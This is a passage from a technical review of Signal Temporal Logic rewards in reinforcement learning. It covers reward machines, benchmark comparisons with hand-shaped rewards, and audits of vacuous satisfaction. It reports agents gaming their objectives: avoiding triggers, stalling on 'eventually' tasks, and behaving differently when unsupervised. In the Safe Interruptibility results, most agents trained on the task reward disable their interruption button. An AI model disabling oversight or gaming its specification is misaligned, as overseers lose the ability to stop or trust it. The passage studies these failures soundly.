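Their first task is a grid world where the agent must pick up a key and open a door. The machine rewards the key and the door separately, while the baseline agent receives the environment's own reward, which comes only when the door opens. They trained five agents of each kind for every grid size from 6×6 to 12×12. With the machine, all the agents learned the task. On the largest grid, the baseline's average reward was 0.197 and its average run lasted 926 steps, which means one of the five agents opened the door. All five baseline agents opened it on the 7×7 grid, but only one did on the smaller 6×6 grid, so luck played a large part. The events in this task are yes/no facts, so the result supports rewarding intermediate steps but provides little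 evidence about robustness scores.

The cart-pole task makes better use of STL. The cart must visit region A on the left, then move to region B on the right and stay there with its pole upright. The agent earns 1 per step at first, 2 after reaching A and 10 while in B. Some agents kept collecting 2 per step and never moved to B. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues described this failure in STL as "eventually{100–200} always{0–300} (x < 0)" and ended the run whenever it occurred. With this rule, all ten training runs reached total rewards of about 3,000, whereas some ended at around 800 without it. However, a designer has to notice a failure like this before writing a formula for it, and still has to choose the rewards of 1, 2 and 10 by hand.

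Results in the third task, simulated highway driving, also depend on the weights. Short formulas detect when the car has been too close to another, too slow or outside the right-hand lane for ten steps, and each has its own penalty. A harsher penalty for leaving the right-hand lane made agents satisfy the long formula about lane use more often.

### Reward machines compiled from STL

Bozkurt and colleagues generate the machine from the formula. It is a kind of timed automaton that can split into several copies, each with its own clock and a share of the reward. The shares add up to 1.

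For the return requirement, a yes/no version works as follows:

- At the start, a single copy watches for visits to a target and earns the full reward at every step.
- On the first step above 3, this copy splits. Half of its share continues to watch, and the other half goes to a new copy whose clock starts at zero. A copy with an open deadline earns nothing, so the reward falls to a half.
- On a second step above 3, the watching copy splits again, and the reward falls to a quarter.
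- If x reaches the centre within 30 steps of the first visit, every deadline is met and the full reward returns.
- If x reaches the centre one step late, the copy from the first visit fails, and its half of the reward is gone for the rest of the run.

The agent therefore has an immediate reason to return, and it receives the clocks and shares as inputs. The standard version also accounts for margins by treating each predicate as uncertain near its boundary. In the experiments, a target counts fully only when x is at least 1 inside it, and the agent starts to lose reward when x comes within 1 of an unsafe limit. A margin beyond 1 earns no extra reward, much like the clipped scores discussed earlier.

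Bozkurt and colleagues prove that, with this method, a policy with an expected return of 1 satisfies the formula with probability 1. A run that earns the full reward r at every step has this return when the discount factor is 1 − r, because r + (1 − r)r + (1 − r)²r + … = 1. If the expected return is below 1, it is in general only a lower bound on the satisfaction probability. The theory requires a different discount factor when the machine is outside its accepting states, but the experiments use 0.99 everywhere, so the proof doesn't strictly apply to the trained agents.

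The experiments used five simulated environments: a cart-pole, two simple robot arms, a larger arm and a robotic hand. In each, x is a horizontal position, shifted and scaled so that the same formulas apply. A partial formula requires the agent to reach x > 3, then x < −3, and always stay between −6 and 6. The full formula adds the 30-step return requirement. Runs last up to 500 steps. Bozkurt and colleagues removed the environments' own rewards, trained every method for 400,000 steps with five seeds, and tested it every 5,000 steps on 100 runs.

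Three of the baselines received the last 5, 50 and 500 values of x, respectively, as extra inputs. A fourth used a recurrent network, which learns what to remember. All four received the formula's online robustness score as their reward at every step.

On the partial formula, agents with the reward machine quickly reached a satisfaction rate of 1. They beat the baselines in every environment except the larger arm, where the baselines were competitive. On the full formula, the baselines did much worse, while agents with the reward machine still satisfied the formula in all or nearly all runs. These results come from learning curves rather than final figures, and the curves pass through a filter that keeps the best recent result. The average scores count every violation as zero, so they don't show how badly a failed run violated the formula.

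Missing information alone can't explain the baselines' problem with the time limit, because the last 50 values of x cover the whole 30-step window and the last 500 cover the whole run. Bozkurt and colleagues conclude that timing is hard to learn from a history of observations when the score is the only reward.

The way the score is calculated suggests a reason. Suppose the agent starts at 0 and each reward is the score of the run so far. The score starts at −3 because the agent has reached neither target. It is still −3 after the agent goes to 4.5 and comes back to 0, because "visit the right, then the left" takes the smaller of its two margins and the left target is still 3 away. If the agent stayed at 4.5 for more than 30 steps, the return requirement now scores −1.5, but the overall score stays at −3 because that is lower. The late return limits the score only once x passes −1.5 on the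 way to the left target, many steps after the mistake. Under the reward machine, the agent starts to lose reward as soon as it enters the target, and a missed deadline makes part of that loss permanent.

The machine changes both the memory and the reward, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributes to the improvement. Bozkurt and colleagues could have separated the two effects by giving the machine's clocks to an agent that learns from the score, or the machine's rewards to an agent with 500 stored values. The ablation by Meng and colleagues suggests that both matter, but it tested a different method and formulas without this kind of deadline.

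The yes/no version of the machine ignores margins, but its satisfaction rate was generally close to that of the graded version. Grading mostly produced higher robustness scores, meaning runs that satisfied the formula with more room to spare. In the earlier patrol experiment by Jones and colleagues, by contrast, an agent trained on satisfaction alone never completed its patrol. The difference is that a yes/no machine still tracks progress and rewards the agent at every step for the parts of the formula that currently hold. An agent needs some reward before it succeeds completely, but that reward doesn't have to depend on margins.

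### Keeping the formula without its score

None of the three 2026 methods uses the full formula's robustness score as its main reward, although Bozkurt et al. and Gómez Ruiz et al. still use long formulas to evaluate complete runs. In 2025, Meng et al. had already reduced the score to a single reward at the end of the run.

Predicate margins have held up better than the full robustness score. The funnel, the graded reward machine and the most effective term in the ablation all use the margin of a predicate in the current state. They avoid the chain of minima and maxima over the whole run, which causes both the history dependence and the masking. Singh and Saha's new rule keeps the chain but softens it, and they tested it only on short windows.

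Dropping the score makes the agent's objective harder to read from the formula. A designer who trains on the score can read the objective directly, but with the newer methods it also depends on a timetable, a tube, a set of weights or the way an automaton divides its reward. Because a high reward no longer implies a high score, evaluating the agent with the original formula provides information that the reward does not.

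### Formulas written by the experimenters

In all of these studies, the researchers wrote the formulas themselves and adapted them to tasks they expected an agent to learn. Small changes to a formula can greatly affect the result. Singh and Saha varied how much forward progress the hopper's formula required. With a threshold of 0.5, the hopper covered a distance of 20.7 and was safe in all 100 test runs, but with a threshold of 1, it went nowhere and was safe in none. Trying several thresholds and keeping the best is a way of tuning the objective, much like tuning the weights of a hand-shaped reward.

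Simulations are good at showing whether an agent can learn to satisfy a given formula, how much training it needs and which parts of a method matter. They are easy to repeat, so researchers can test many seeds and remove one component at a time. But if the formula also defines success, a high satisfaction rate can't reveal that the formula was wrong. Independent measures can help. Singh and Saha also recorded distance, and the walker with the higher exact score covered less than half as much ground as the one trained on their new rule. Jagabathula and colleagues describe their wheeled robot as avoiding its obstacles for all 35 seconds, but the formula requires it to avoid one obstacle only for the first 20 seconds and the other only from 20 to 30 seconds. A robot that drove through the second obstacle at 32 seconds would still count as a success.

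## Simulation experiments: formula-based against hand-shaped rewards

Since 2016, researchers have tested whether formula-based rewards do better than hand-shaped ones by training the same algorithm on each. The results depend a great deal on who wrote the hand-shaped reward and how the researchers measured success.

### Early tests

Li and colleagues began with two tasks for their simulated three-joint arm. The first was the reaching task with two obstacles from the opening section. In the second, the tip had to visit three goals among three obstacles in a fixed order, without returning to any goal. On each task, they compared the robustness score as a reward with two alternatives, one that gave fixed amounts and one based on weighted distances. For the distance reward, they searched a grid of weights and reported the best result. They trained each version with four random seeds and compared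 the robustness scores of the resulting trajectories.

On the first task, the tuned distance reward did about as well as the robustness score. On the second task, the robustness score did much better, and the arm learned nothing useful from the fixed rewards because it received them too rarely.

Li and colleagues then trained a physical Baxter robot to put a slice of bread in a toaster. The formula said that the hand must never hit the table or the toaster, must eventually reach the slot, and must keep its gripper closed until then and open afterwards. The hand-shaped reward at each step was

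−c₁ · (distance to slot) + c₂ · (distance to toaster) − c₃ · (gripper error),

where the correct gripper position changed from closed to open once the hand had come within 3 centimetres of the slot. Training consisted of 800 attempts of about six seconds each, or some 80 minutes of movement. In ten test trials, the policy trained on the formula succeeded every time. The other policy never learned when to open the gripper.

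Whether the toast ends up in the toaster is a better measure of success than a robustness score, but the hand-shaped reward used for comparison was weak. The slot is part of the toaster, so the first two terms of that reward pull the robot's hand in opposite directions. Li and colleagues tuned its three weights manually because an exhaustive search on a physical robot wasn't feasible. They also had to manually rescale the gripper's margin in the formula to match the others. The printed robustness score has a maximum where "neither the table nor the toaster" requires a minimum, so, taken literally, it penalises the hand only for being in both regions at once.

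In 2019, Balakrishnan and Deshmukh, in *Structured Reward Shaping using Signal Temporal Logic specifications*, tried to give the agent feedback before the end of a run. They cut each run into short slices and rewarded each state with the formula's score over the rest of its slice. Their first test was the cart-pole. The usual reward was 1 per step while the pole stayed within 12° of upright and the cart within 2 units of the centre, and −10 otherwise. An agent can collect this reward while the cart slowly drifts, which Balakrishnan and Deshmukh regard as reward hacking. Their formula was

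always (eventually speed < 0.01, and tilt < 2°, and displacement < 0.5).

Early in training, agents with this formula kept the pole up for longer than agents with the usual reward. But the formula also had much tighter limits, so the improvement may not have come from the logic. The published curves show balancing time and reward but not drift, so we can't tell from them whether the formula fixed the drift that motivated it.

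The second test was a simulated quadrotor that had to fly to a random point. Its hand-shaped reward came from an earlier quadrotor study by other researchers:

−(0.004 · distance + 0.0002 · tilt + 0.0003 · turning rate + 0.0005 · speed).

The formula was "always (eventually{0–5 s} within 5 cm of the goal, and turning rate at most 5° per second)". Balakrishnan and Deshmukh conclude that the agent learned faster and better with the formula than with the hand-shaped reward. Their evidence is a pair of learning curves, each showing an agent's own reward on a normalised scale. The curves show how quickly each agent improved on its own reward, but not which one flew better.

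Later work built on both methods. Hamilton, Robinette and Johnson (2022), in *Training Agents to Satisfy Timed and Untimed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, developed STLGym, a tool that adds STL rewards to standard training environments, and reused formulas from the 2019 study. They report that it trains agents to satisfy specifications better than traditional rewards do, and that it can refine a policy that has already learned a task. The comparison with traditional rewards uses the formula itself as the measure of success. The case studies, which also form a chapter of Hamilton's dissertation, *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022), use a pendulum and a cart-pole. Users of STLGym can split a requirement into several specifications and weight each one, although formulas were supposed to remove the need for such weights.

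### Eight tasks with ranked requirements

The broadest of these comparisons tested both early methods against rewards written by experts. *Hierarchical Potential-based Reward Shaping from Task Specifications* (Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method called HPRS. The 2025 journal version, *HPRS*, tests it on eight simulated tasks.

The designer sorts requirements into safety, target and comfort. For a race car, the safety requirement is never to hit a wall and the target is to complete a lap. The five comfort requirements are to stay near the centre of the track, keep above a minimum speed and below a maximum, steer gently, and change the controls smoothly. A safety requirement scores 0 or 1. Each of the others rises from 0 at its worst possible violation to 1 when it holds, and further margin earns nothing. With one safety requirement, these scores combine into a potential:

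Ψ = safety + safety · target + safety · target · (sum of comfort scores)

At each step, the agent receives the change in Ψ, plus 1 if the target holds. Because of the multiplication, comfort counts for little until the agent is safe and close to its target. HPRS uses the margins of single predicates instead of the minimum over a whole formula.

The researchers trained ten agents per task with each reward and tested each agent in 50 runs. The table gives the share of runs that met all safety requirements and reached the target. "Whole-run score" is the method of Li and colleagues, and "sliced score" is that of Balakrishnan and Deshmukh.

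| Task | Hand-shaped | Whole-run score | Sliced score | HPRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole with obstacle | 78% | 0% | 0% | 87% |
| Lunar lander with obstacle | 72% | 0% | 49% | 91% |
| Two-legged walker, flat ground | 99% | 45% | 0% | 96% |
| Two-legged walker, obstacles | 29% | 0% | 0% | 85% |
| Race car | 74% | 32% | 0% | 73% |
| Race car behind another car | 97% | 12% | 0% | 99% |
| Four-legged ant | 96% | 0% | 0% | 90% |
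| Humanoid | 99% | 0% | 0% | 74% |

The hand-shaped reward beat both robustness rewards on every task. Many agents trained on the whole-run score became too cautious. On the humanoid, for example, they were safe in 99% of runs but never reached the target. *HPRS* attributes such failures to masking, in which one dominant requirement can hide the others in a task with as many as seven.

The formulas may also have contributed to the zeros. In the cart-pole task, the agent has to tilt the pole to get under an obstacle, while a comfort requirement favours keeping it balanced. If that requirement becomes an "always" clause in the formula, no successful run can satisfy it. The researchers also had to re-implement the older methods, so details of their implementation may partly explain the zeros.

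HPRS and the hand-shaped rewards each scored higher on four of the eight tasks. HPRS had the higher average, 87% against 81%, but the difference came from the walker with obstacles. On the other seven tasks, HPRS averaged 87% and the hand-shaped rewards 88%. The largest lead for a hand-shaped reward was 25 percentage points, on the humanoid.

If the measure also includes comfort, HPRS leads on seven of the eight tasks. This comparison is less fair, because the HPRS agents were trained on these exact comfort requirements, while the hand-shaped rewards came with the original environments. On the race car, for example, the two rewards are practically tied on safety and target, but HPRS leads by 0.33 to 0.20 when comfort is included.

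*HPRS* includes a proof that adding the changes in Ψ doesn't alter which policy is best. Without discounting, the changes over a run add up to the last value of Ψ minus the first. If the proof applied to the trained agents, the comfort requirements could affect how fast an agent learned but not which policy was best. Yet after they were added, the walker on flat ground kept its body level 80% of the time, up from 33%.

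One reason may be that the walkers trained with a discount factor of 0.99. The changes then no longer cancel, and about 1% of Ψ remains as a reward at every step. Over a long run, this adds up to roughly the average value of Ψ. That value can reach 6 for the walker, compared with 1 for reaching the end of the field. The comfort requirements can therefore change the objective, and their relative importance depends on how many the designer writes.

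The researchers also ran their driving policies on physical one-tenth-scale race cars. One car completed a full lap, and another followed a leading car at a safe distance. The researchers didn't test a policy trained with a hand-shaped reward on the cars, so these tests show that HPRS policies can work on hardware but not that they work better.

### A quadruped with three gaits

*Learning Gait-Aware Quadruped Locomotion with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Atasever, Azbijari and colleagues, 2026) trains a single policy for a simulated Barkour, Google's four-legged robot. The policy is meant to walk at up to 0.7 metres per second, trot at up to 1.7, and bound at higher speeds, landing the forelegs together and then the hind legs. The STL templates cover safety, speed and gait. One, for example, sets a minimum share of time for which only a diagonal pair of feet is on the ground. The reward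 is a weighted sum of the three groups' smoothed scores over the last 30 steps (0.6 seconds), minus a penalty for motor effort.

The hand-shaped reward came from the original Barkour paper. Atasever and colleagues trained policies with each reward for 400 million steps, using the same network and algorithm settings. They tested each policy in 20 runs at each commanded speed and counted a run as successful if the robot's average speed was within 15% of that speed. They measured energy use as the energy spent divided by the product of the robot's weight and the distance covered.

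| Commanded speed (m/s) | Energy, STL | Energy, hand-shaped | Success, STL | Success, hand-shaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.9 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 100% | 100% |
| 2.0 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 100% | 0% |
| 2.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 70% | 0% |

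The policy trained with the hand-shaped reward used less energy than the STL policy at speeds up to 1 metre per second, and about half as much at the lowest speed. Atasever and colleagues warn that the short distances inflate energy figures at low speeds, but this applies to both policies. The STL policy was more efficient from 1.3 metres per second upwards. Both policies followed every commanded speed within the training range, which ended at 1.9 metres per second, and their success differed only at 2.0 and 2.1 metres per second.

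The STL policy's main advantage was its gait. From videos, the researchers judged that only this policy used the intended gait at every speed, while the hand-shaped policy reached 1.9 metres per second without bounding. This shows that a formula can specify a gait, but the comparison did not include a hand-shaped reward with terms for the same three gaits.

The formulas also depended on hand-shaped rewards. Atasever and colleagues set their thresholds from 50 runs of each of three specialist policies, which they had trained with a revised version of the Barkour reward. A designer starting from nothing would have to do that work before defining the STL reward.

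Changes of gait were less reliable than steady running. With the 30-step window, the robot succeeded in switching from a trot to a bound in 0 to 35% of runs, depending on the speeds. A 10-step window raised this to 50–90%, but the robot then succeeded in slowing from a bound to a trot in at most 10% of runs. With a 20-step window, switching from a bound to a trot worked in at least 85% of runs, and switching from a trot to a bound in at most 30%. The requirement doesn't determine the window length, and none of the three lengths worked well in both directions.

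Two months later, in *From LLM-Generated Specifications to Learned Quadruped Locomotion* (Atasever, Azbijari and colleagues, 2026), the same group had two language models, GPT-5.5 and Qwen 3.6, each propose formula templates, and again took the thresholds from the specialist runs. The researchers dropped any formula that the specialists violated at more than half of the moments checked. They also tested Text2Reward, in which GPT-5.5 writes ordinary reward code that depends on the current step.

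Without a prescribed gait, the results were mixed:

- With Qwen's formulas, the robot fell in every run from 1.6 metres per second upwards.
- With the hand-shaped reward, it never fell, and it followed every speed up to 1.9.
- With GPT-5.5's formulas or its reward code, it succeeded at every speed. The reward code used less energy up to 1.6, and the formulas used less from 1.9.

At 0.3 metres per second, both GPT-5.5 policies took rapid, bouncing steps that the researchers call "visibly unnatural". The 100% success rate did not reflect this.

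With prescribed gaits, the human-written formulas did best. Qwen's formulas also reached 100% success at every speed, but produced the wrong gait at speeds up to 1.3 metres per second. With GPT-5.5's formulas, the robot missed the commanded speed at 1.9 metres per second and above, and with GPT-5.5's reward code it fell at those speeds.

Qwen's perfect success rate came from the shortest window, which covers only the current step and the one before. An "always" over two steps is close to an ordinary reward on the current state. With a 30-step window, success fell to 28%. The researchers suggest that a long window keeps old violations in the reward, which makes it hard for the agent to learn which action caused them. However, the July study found that only windows of 10 steps or more produced the intended gaits consistently.

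The success rate for the human-written formulas at 2.1 metres per second also changed, from 70% in July to 100% in September. A different window or another training run could explain this. Twenty runs of one policy don't measure how much results vary between training runs.

### Yardsticks and tuning

Comparing agents by their robustness scores favours the agent trained on robustness. In Li and colleagues' arm experiment, the tip must come within 0.2 of the goal, so a tip that comes to rest 0.15 away scores at most 0.05, while one exactly on the goal can score 0.2. Both satisfy the reaching clause, so the second agent can score four times as high without succeeding more often. Comparing the share of runs that satisfy the formula would remove this bias towards larger margins, but it would still measure only the aspects of behaviour that the formula covers.

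Measures outside the formula, such as whether the toast is in the toaster or the robot's actual speed, are more convincing. By these measures, the formula-based reward did clearly better in the toast test and matched the Barkour reward across the range of training speeds. An outside measure can also leave out something important, as the bouncing quadruped showed.

Unequal tuning has favored hand-shaped rewards in some experiments and formula-based rewards in others. For some tasks, *HPRS* tuned the learning algorithm's settings with the original hand-shaped reward and then used them for every method, which should help the hand-shaped reward. The September quadruped study used the best of five window lengths for each language model's formulas, while the Barkour reward was a fixed design. The hand-shaped quadrotor reward was also a fixed design, and Balakrishnan and Deshmukh wrote the competing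 formula themselves.

A fairer test would have one designer write a formula and another write a reward by hand, for the same task and with the same number of trial runs. Someone else would judge the resulting behaviour, using criteria that neither designer had seen. This would measure the whole process of designing a reward, including the trial and error that published comparisons mostly leave out.

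### Learning speed, success and design effort

In these experiments, some formula-based rewards led to faster learning, but raw robustness scores did not do so consistently. Li and colleagues found faster learning with the whole-run score on both arm tasks, but agents trained on the same kind of score seldom learned anything useful in the eight-task comparison. In that comparison, agents trained with HPRS, which gives feedback at every step, learned faster than those trained with hand-shaped rewards, so part of HPRS's lead on the walker with obstacles may reflect the limited training budget of three million steps.

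Formula-based rewards had their clearest advantages where the order or timing of events mattered, as in the experiments with three goals, the gripper and the gaits. For simpler goals, such as reaching a point or following a speed, expert-written rewards usually did as well on task success. Of these comparisons, only the toast test ran both kinds of policy on a physical robot, with one task and ten trials per policy.

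Using a formula doesn't necessarily reduce the number of choices a designer has to make. The quadrotor's hand-shaped reward has four coefficients, for distance, tilt, turning rate and speed, but only their three ratios matter, because doubling all four leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. The formula has three thresholds (5 centimetres, 5 seconds and 5° per second), and training on it also requires a slice length, which Balakrishnan and Deshmukh set to 100 steps. The designer therefore chooses four numbers for the formula, compared with three for the hand-shaped reward. The formula's score also compares metres with degrees per second, so the designer implicitly makes a fifth choice about how to scale one relative to the other.

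More complex behaviour requires many more numbers. The quadruped's templates contain over 30 thresholds across the three gaits, and its reward has ten weights, a window length and a smoothing setting. Atasever and colleagues fitted most of these to the specialists' runs instead of setting them by hand. The toast, quadrotor and quadruped studies don't report the hours spent on either kind of reward, so they can't show that formulas save work.

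The numbers in a formula are easier to understand than the coefficients in a hand-shaped reward, which may matter more than how many there are. A customer can say whether 5 centimetres is close enough, but judging a coefficient of 0.0005 requires training an agent. However, a number that is easy to understand may still have no effect on training. The quadrotor simulation ran at 200 steps per second, so each slice of 100 steps lasted half a second, and the agent's reward never depended on anything further ahead. Changing the 5-second deadline to 2 or 20 seconds would not have changed any reward.

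## Audits of trained agents: satisfying the formula but not its purpose

A satisfaction rate measures how often an agent meets its formula, but not how it does so. Researchers who audit trained agents check whether each clause made any difference in the successful runs. They have found some agents that satisfy a clause by avoiding the situation it covers, and others that satisfy the formula by never finishing the task.

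### Avoiding the trigger

Many requirements are conditional: whenever one thing happens, another must follow. Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, studies such a requirement in FrozenLake, a small grid world where an agent has to reach a goal without falling into holes. One square has the label "act" and another has the label "reset". The formula is

eventually goal, and always not hole, and always (if act, then eventually reset).

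Two eight-move paths satisfy the formula. One visits act and later visits reset. The other never visits act, so the last clause holds only because its condition never arises, which is called vacuous satisfaction. Both paths have the same satisfaction probability and task reward, so an ordinary evaluation can't distinguish them.

Avoiding the trigger may be what the designer wants. If "act" means spilling a chemical and "reset" means cleaning it up, an agent that never spills anything is better than one that spills and cleans up. But the agent that avoids spills has never learned to respond to one, which is a problem if somebody else spills the chemical.

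A yes/no reward is the same whether an agent avoids the act region or enters it and later resets, but a robustness score can be higher for avoidance. At each moment, the score of "if act, then eventually reset" is the larger of the act margin with its sign reversed and the best reset margin still to come. The score for "always" is the smallest of these scores over the run. An agent that stays at least 3 units outside the act region therefore scores at least 3 on the clause. While an agent is inside the region, the sign-reversed act margin is zero or negative, so only the reset margin can make the score positive. If the agent's best later reset margin is 1, the clause scores at most 1.

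The rest of the formula limits this effect, because "and" takes the smallest of its clauses' scores. If the goal clause can't score more than 0.5, both agents get 0.5 and are equal again. But if the best possible reset margin is 0.2, the avoiding agent still scores 0.5 and the resetting agent scores 0.2. The avoiding agent scores higher when the best possible margin for the required response is smaller than the margins on the other clauses.

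An agent can also learn from failed runs to avoid the trigger. Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković (2025), in *RTAMT*, a paper on software for monitoring STL formulas, use the example "always (if request ≥ 3, then eventually{0–5} grant ≥ 3)". In one run, the request signal rises 1 above its threshold and the grant signal stays 2 below its threshold. The score is max(−1, −2) = −1. Raising the grant by 0.5 leaves the score at −1, while lowering the request by 0.5 improves it to −0.5. Yamaguchi and colleagues note that the easiest way to satisfy the formula is to lower the request until no response is due. If an agent's behaviour affects the request signal, training on this score rewards the agent for lowering the request.

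Adding "eventually act" to the formula rules out avoidance, but it would also make an agent spill chemicals in order to clean them up. A safer fix is to trigger the condition from outside, for example by starting some training runs with a spill already on the floor. The agent can't avoid the condition in those runs, so its score depends on how it responds. Bacchiani recommends adding scenarios that force the trigger, but doesn't test whether training on them works.

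### Measuring vacuity

Engineers who verify hardware and software have long known this problem as antecedent failure. In *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos (2016) explain that a modelling error may prevent any request from occurring. The model then satisfies "every request eventually gets an acknowledgement", even if it would handle requests incorrectly. Their debugging software flags recorded runs that satisfy a requirement vacuously.

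A simple way to detect vacuity is to make the response impossible and evaluate the formula again. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) describes this test for models of systems, and Bacchiani applies it to the runs of trained agents. If reset can never happen, the FrozenLake clause becomes "always not act". A successful run that also satisfies the changed formula didn't need the reset. The agent's vacuity score is the share of such runs among its successes:

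V = P(the run satisfies the changed formula, given that it satisfies the original).

An agent that never succeeds has no vacuity score V. To interpret the other agents' scores, Bacchiani computes the lowest V that any policy can achieve at a required satisfaction probability. If this minimum is high, the environment makes the clause irrelevant. Bacchiani also compares each agent with other trained agents that have nearly the same satisfaction probability and task reward. An agent whose V is above their average is more vacuous than its success requires.

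Yamaguchi and colleagues offer a graded test called output robustness, which holds the input signals fixed and measures only the margin of the response. In a run where the request peaks 1 below its threshold, the ordinary score is +1 but the output robustness is infinite, which shows that the run never tested the response. In the failed run above, output robustness is −2, the amount by which the grant actually fell short.

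Output robustness works for diagnosis but would be a poor reward for an agent that can influence its inputs. The agent could get an infinite score on the clause by avoiding its trigger. In a larger formula joined by "and", the other clauses would keep the overall score finite, but this clause could never lower the score of an agent that avoids the trigger.

### What the audits found

Bacchiani trained agents with three kinds of reward. The task reward comes from the environment and does not depend on the formula. The agent receives the sparse reward once, at the end of a run that satisfies the formula. The shaped reward adds feedback at every step, based on how close the run is to satisfying the formula.

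In FrozenLake, 44 of the 50 agents trained with the sparse reward were more vacuous than matched alternatives. Their V was on average 0.237 higher than that of their matched alternatives, while the V of agents trained with the shaped reward was on average 0.165 lower. The task reward had no clear effect. These results persisted when Bacchiani changed the size of the rewards, the learning settings and the learning algorithm.

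Avoidance was common with every reward, which is hard to see from the averages. This FrozenLake world has no randomness, so each trained agent repeats one path and its V is either 0 or 1. The published averages match 44 avoiding agents out of 50 with the sparse reward, 28 of the 49 successful ones with the task reward, and 24 of 50 with the shaped reward. Avoiding agents were in the minority only with the shaped reward, and even then almost half of the agents never practised the reset.

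Elsewhere, whether the agents satisfied the formula at all often depended on the reward. Three of the environments in the table come from AI Safety Gridworlds, a published set of small test worlds. The Shield grids come from a benchmark for methods that block unsafe actions.

| Environment and requirement | Task reward | Sparse reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Interruptibility: reach the goal without disabling the interruption button | 47 of 50 agents disable it | None of 50 disable it | None of 50 disable it |
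| Absent Supervisor: reach the goal and avoid punishable behaviour when unsupervised | All 50 agents satisfy it half the time | All 50 agents satisfy it half the time | All 50 agents always satisfy it |
| Whisky and Gold: reach the gold without drinking whisky, which makes later moves unreliable | 27 of 50 agents always satisfy it | 50 of 50 always satisfy it | 50 of 50 always satisfy it |
| Shield SGW9: visit all colours, avoid walls and do not linger at bombs | 0 of 28 runs find a satisfying policy | 0 of 28 | 28 of 28 |
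| Shield SGW15: visit all colours and keep away from a moving enemy | 0 of 11 runs find a satisfying policy | 0 of 11 | 11 of 11 |

The Shield failures persisted after a million training episodes with the task reward and two million with the sparse reward. But in Whisky and Gold, longer training fixed the agents trained with the task reward.

Vacuity did not always come from the reward, and it was not always a fault. In Taxi, the agent had to revisit a maintenance point after any warning, but all the trained agents avoided the warning. In one OfficeWorld task, every agent avoided the forbidden decorations by taking a detour that had no disadvantage. Another OfficeWorld formula allowed the agent to collect coffee and mail in either order, so each agent left one option unused, and Bacchiani's test counted that option as vacuous. In Water Tank, the controller had to stay in a new mode for a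 minimum time after each switch. The physics of the tank forced it to switch, so agents with formula-based rewards did exercise these clauses.

### What carries over to graded scores

Bacchiani chose these small worlds with yes/no logic because exact methods can compute the best policy and the lowest possible vacuity. In larger systems, auditors would have to estimate both from samples.

The test also works for STL, because an STL formula has a yes/no verdict too and an auditor can replace the response with a predicate that never holds. The rates in the table do not apply to agents trained on robustness scores. The shaped reward measures progress towards satisfying the formula, not physical margins, so its success in the Shield grids is not evidence that robustness scores would also succeed. The arithmetic shows that agents trained on robustness scores have an incentive to avoid their triggers,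 but how often they would learn to do so is an open question.

In Safe Interruptibility, interruptions stop the agent in half of its runs, so an agent that leaves the button alone satisfies the formula at most 50% of the time. An agent that disables the button always reaches the goal but never satisfies the formula, which forbids touching the button. The sparse reward therefore favours leaving the button alone, but a graded score could reverse this result.

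Now suppose the agent must come within 0.5 of the goal and stay at least 0.5 away from the button. If it leaves the button alone, an interruption stops it 3 units short of the goal in half of its runs. It scores −2.5 in those runs and at most 0.5 in the others, for an average of at most −1. If it presses the button, it scores −0.5 every time, so an agent that maximises the average score would press it. Raising all scores below −0.5 to −0.5 fixes this example, because leaving the button alone can then average 0.

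The button clause matters even for a yes/no reward. If the formula were only "eventually goal", disabling the button would raise the satisfaction probability from 50% to 100%. The agents in the table left the button alone because someone had anticipated the exploit and forbidden it.

### Removing a clause and retraining

Bacchiani proves that weakening or removing a clause, training a new agent and comparing it with the original can be a misleading test of whether the clause influenced training. Suppose every run that satisfies a strong formula also satisfies a weaker one, and some policy satisfies the strong formula with probability 1. That policy also satisfies the weak formula with probability 1, so it is optimal under both sparse rewards. If the two trained agents differ, the difference may only reflect which of several equally good policies the learner found each time.

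The proof also covers the shaped reward, which, like HPRS, rewards changes in a measure of progress. Without discounting, the total reward depends only on the measure's starting and final values, and the final value depends only on whether the run satisfied the formula. The expected total is therefore c + k·P, where P is the satisfaction probability, c is a constant and k is positive, so maximising it is the same as maximising P.

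The sparse and shaped rewards therefore have the same optimal policies. In FrozenLake, agents trained on either reward were optimal, so shaping only changed which optimal path they tended to find. In the Shield grids, shaping made it easier to learn a solution that already existed under the sparse reward.

A valid comparison needs objectives that can't share a solution. Bacchiani trained 50 FrozenLake agents to visit act and another 50 to avoid it, with the same task reward available to both groups. Every agent learned its objective, and the squares the two groups visited differed far more than chance would explain. The formula clearly influenced training, even though removing a clause may not show this.

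Robustness scores can have the same problem when the removed clause never limits the score. In other cases, removing the clause can change which margins are worth increasing. Suppose a policy has the highest average score on the weaker formula, and the removed clause always scores at least as much as the rest under that policy. Putting the clause back doesn't lower this policy's score and can't raise any other policy's, so the policy is optimal with or without it. An agent that stays 3 units from the trigger fits this description if the other clauses can't score above 3. Comparing it with an agent trained without the clause might show no difference.

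### Delaying an "eventually" task

An "eventually" requirement with no deadline lets an agent put off its task for a very long time. *Policy Optimization with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints* (Voloshin, Le and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that finds the policy that minimizes a cost function among those most likely to satisfy an LTL formula. In one example, a robot must keep walking between a coffee room and an office forever. If it mostly stays put but has a small chance of leaving at each step, it will still visit both rooms infinitely often with probability 1.

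If staying put has a lower cost than walking, the method favours this behaviour. In a similar example with made-up costs, Voloshin and colleagues compare two policies. One picks among the permitted actions at random, at an average cost of 5 per step, and the other takes only the lowest-cost actions, at a cost of 4. The second policy doesn't satisfy the formula by itself, but it does once the agent has a tiny chance of taking other actions, and the cost stays close to 4.

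Voloshin and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting policy may take exponential time to complete a single loop. For example, if a loop requires five moves in a row, each with a one in ten probability, completing it takes about 100,000 attempts on average.

They suggest adding a deadline to the formula, which is easy in STL. "Always (eventually{0–10 minutes} in the office)" rules out absences longer than ten minutes, but visiting earlier within that limit still doesn't raise the score.

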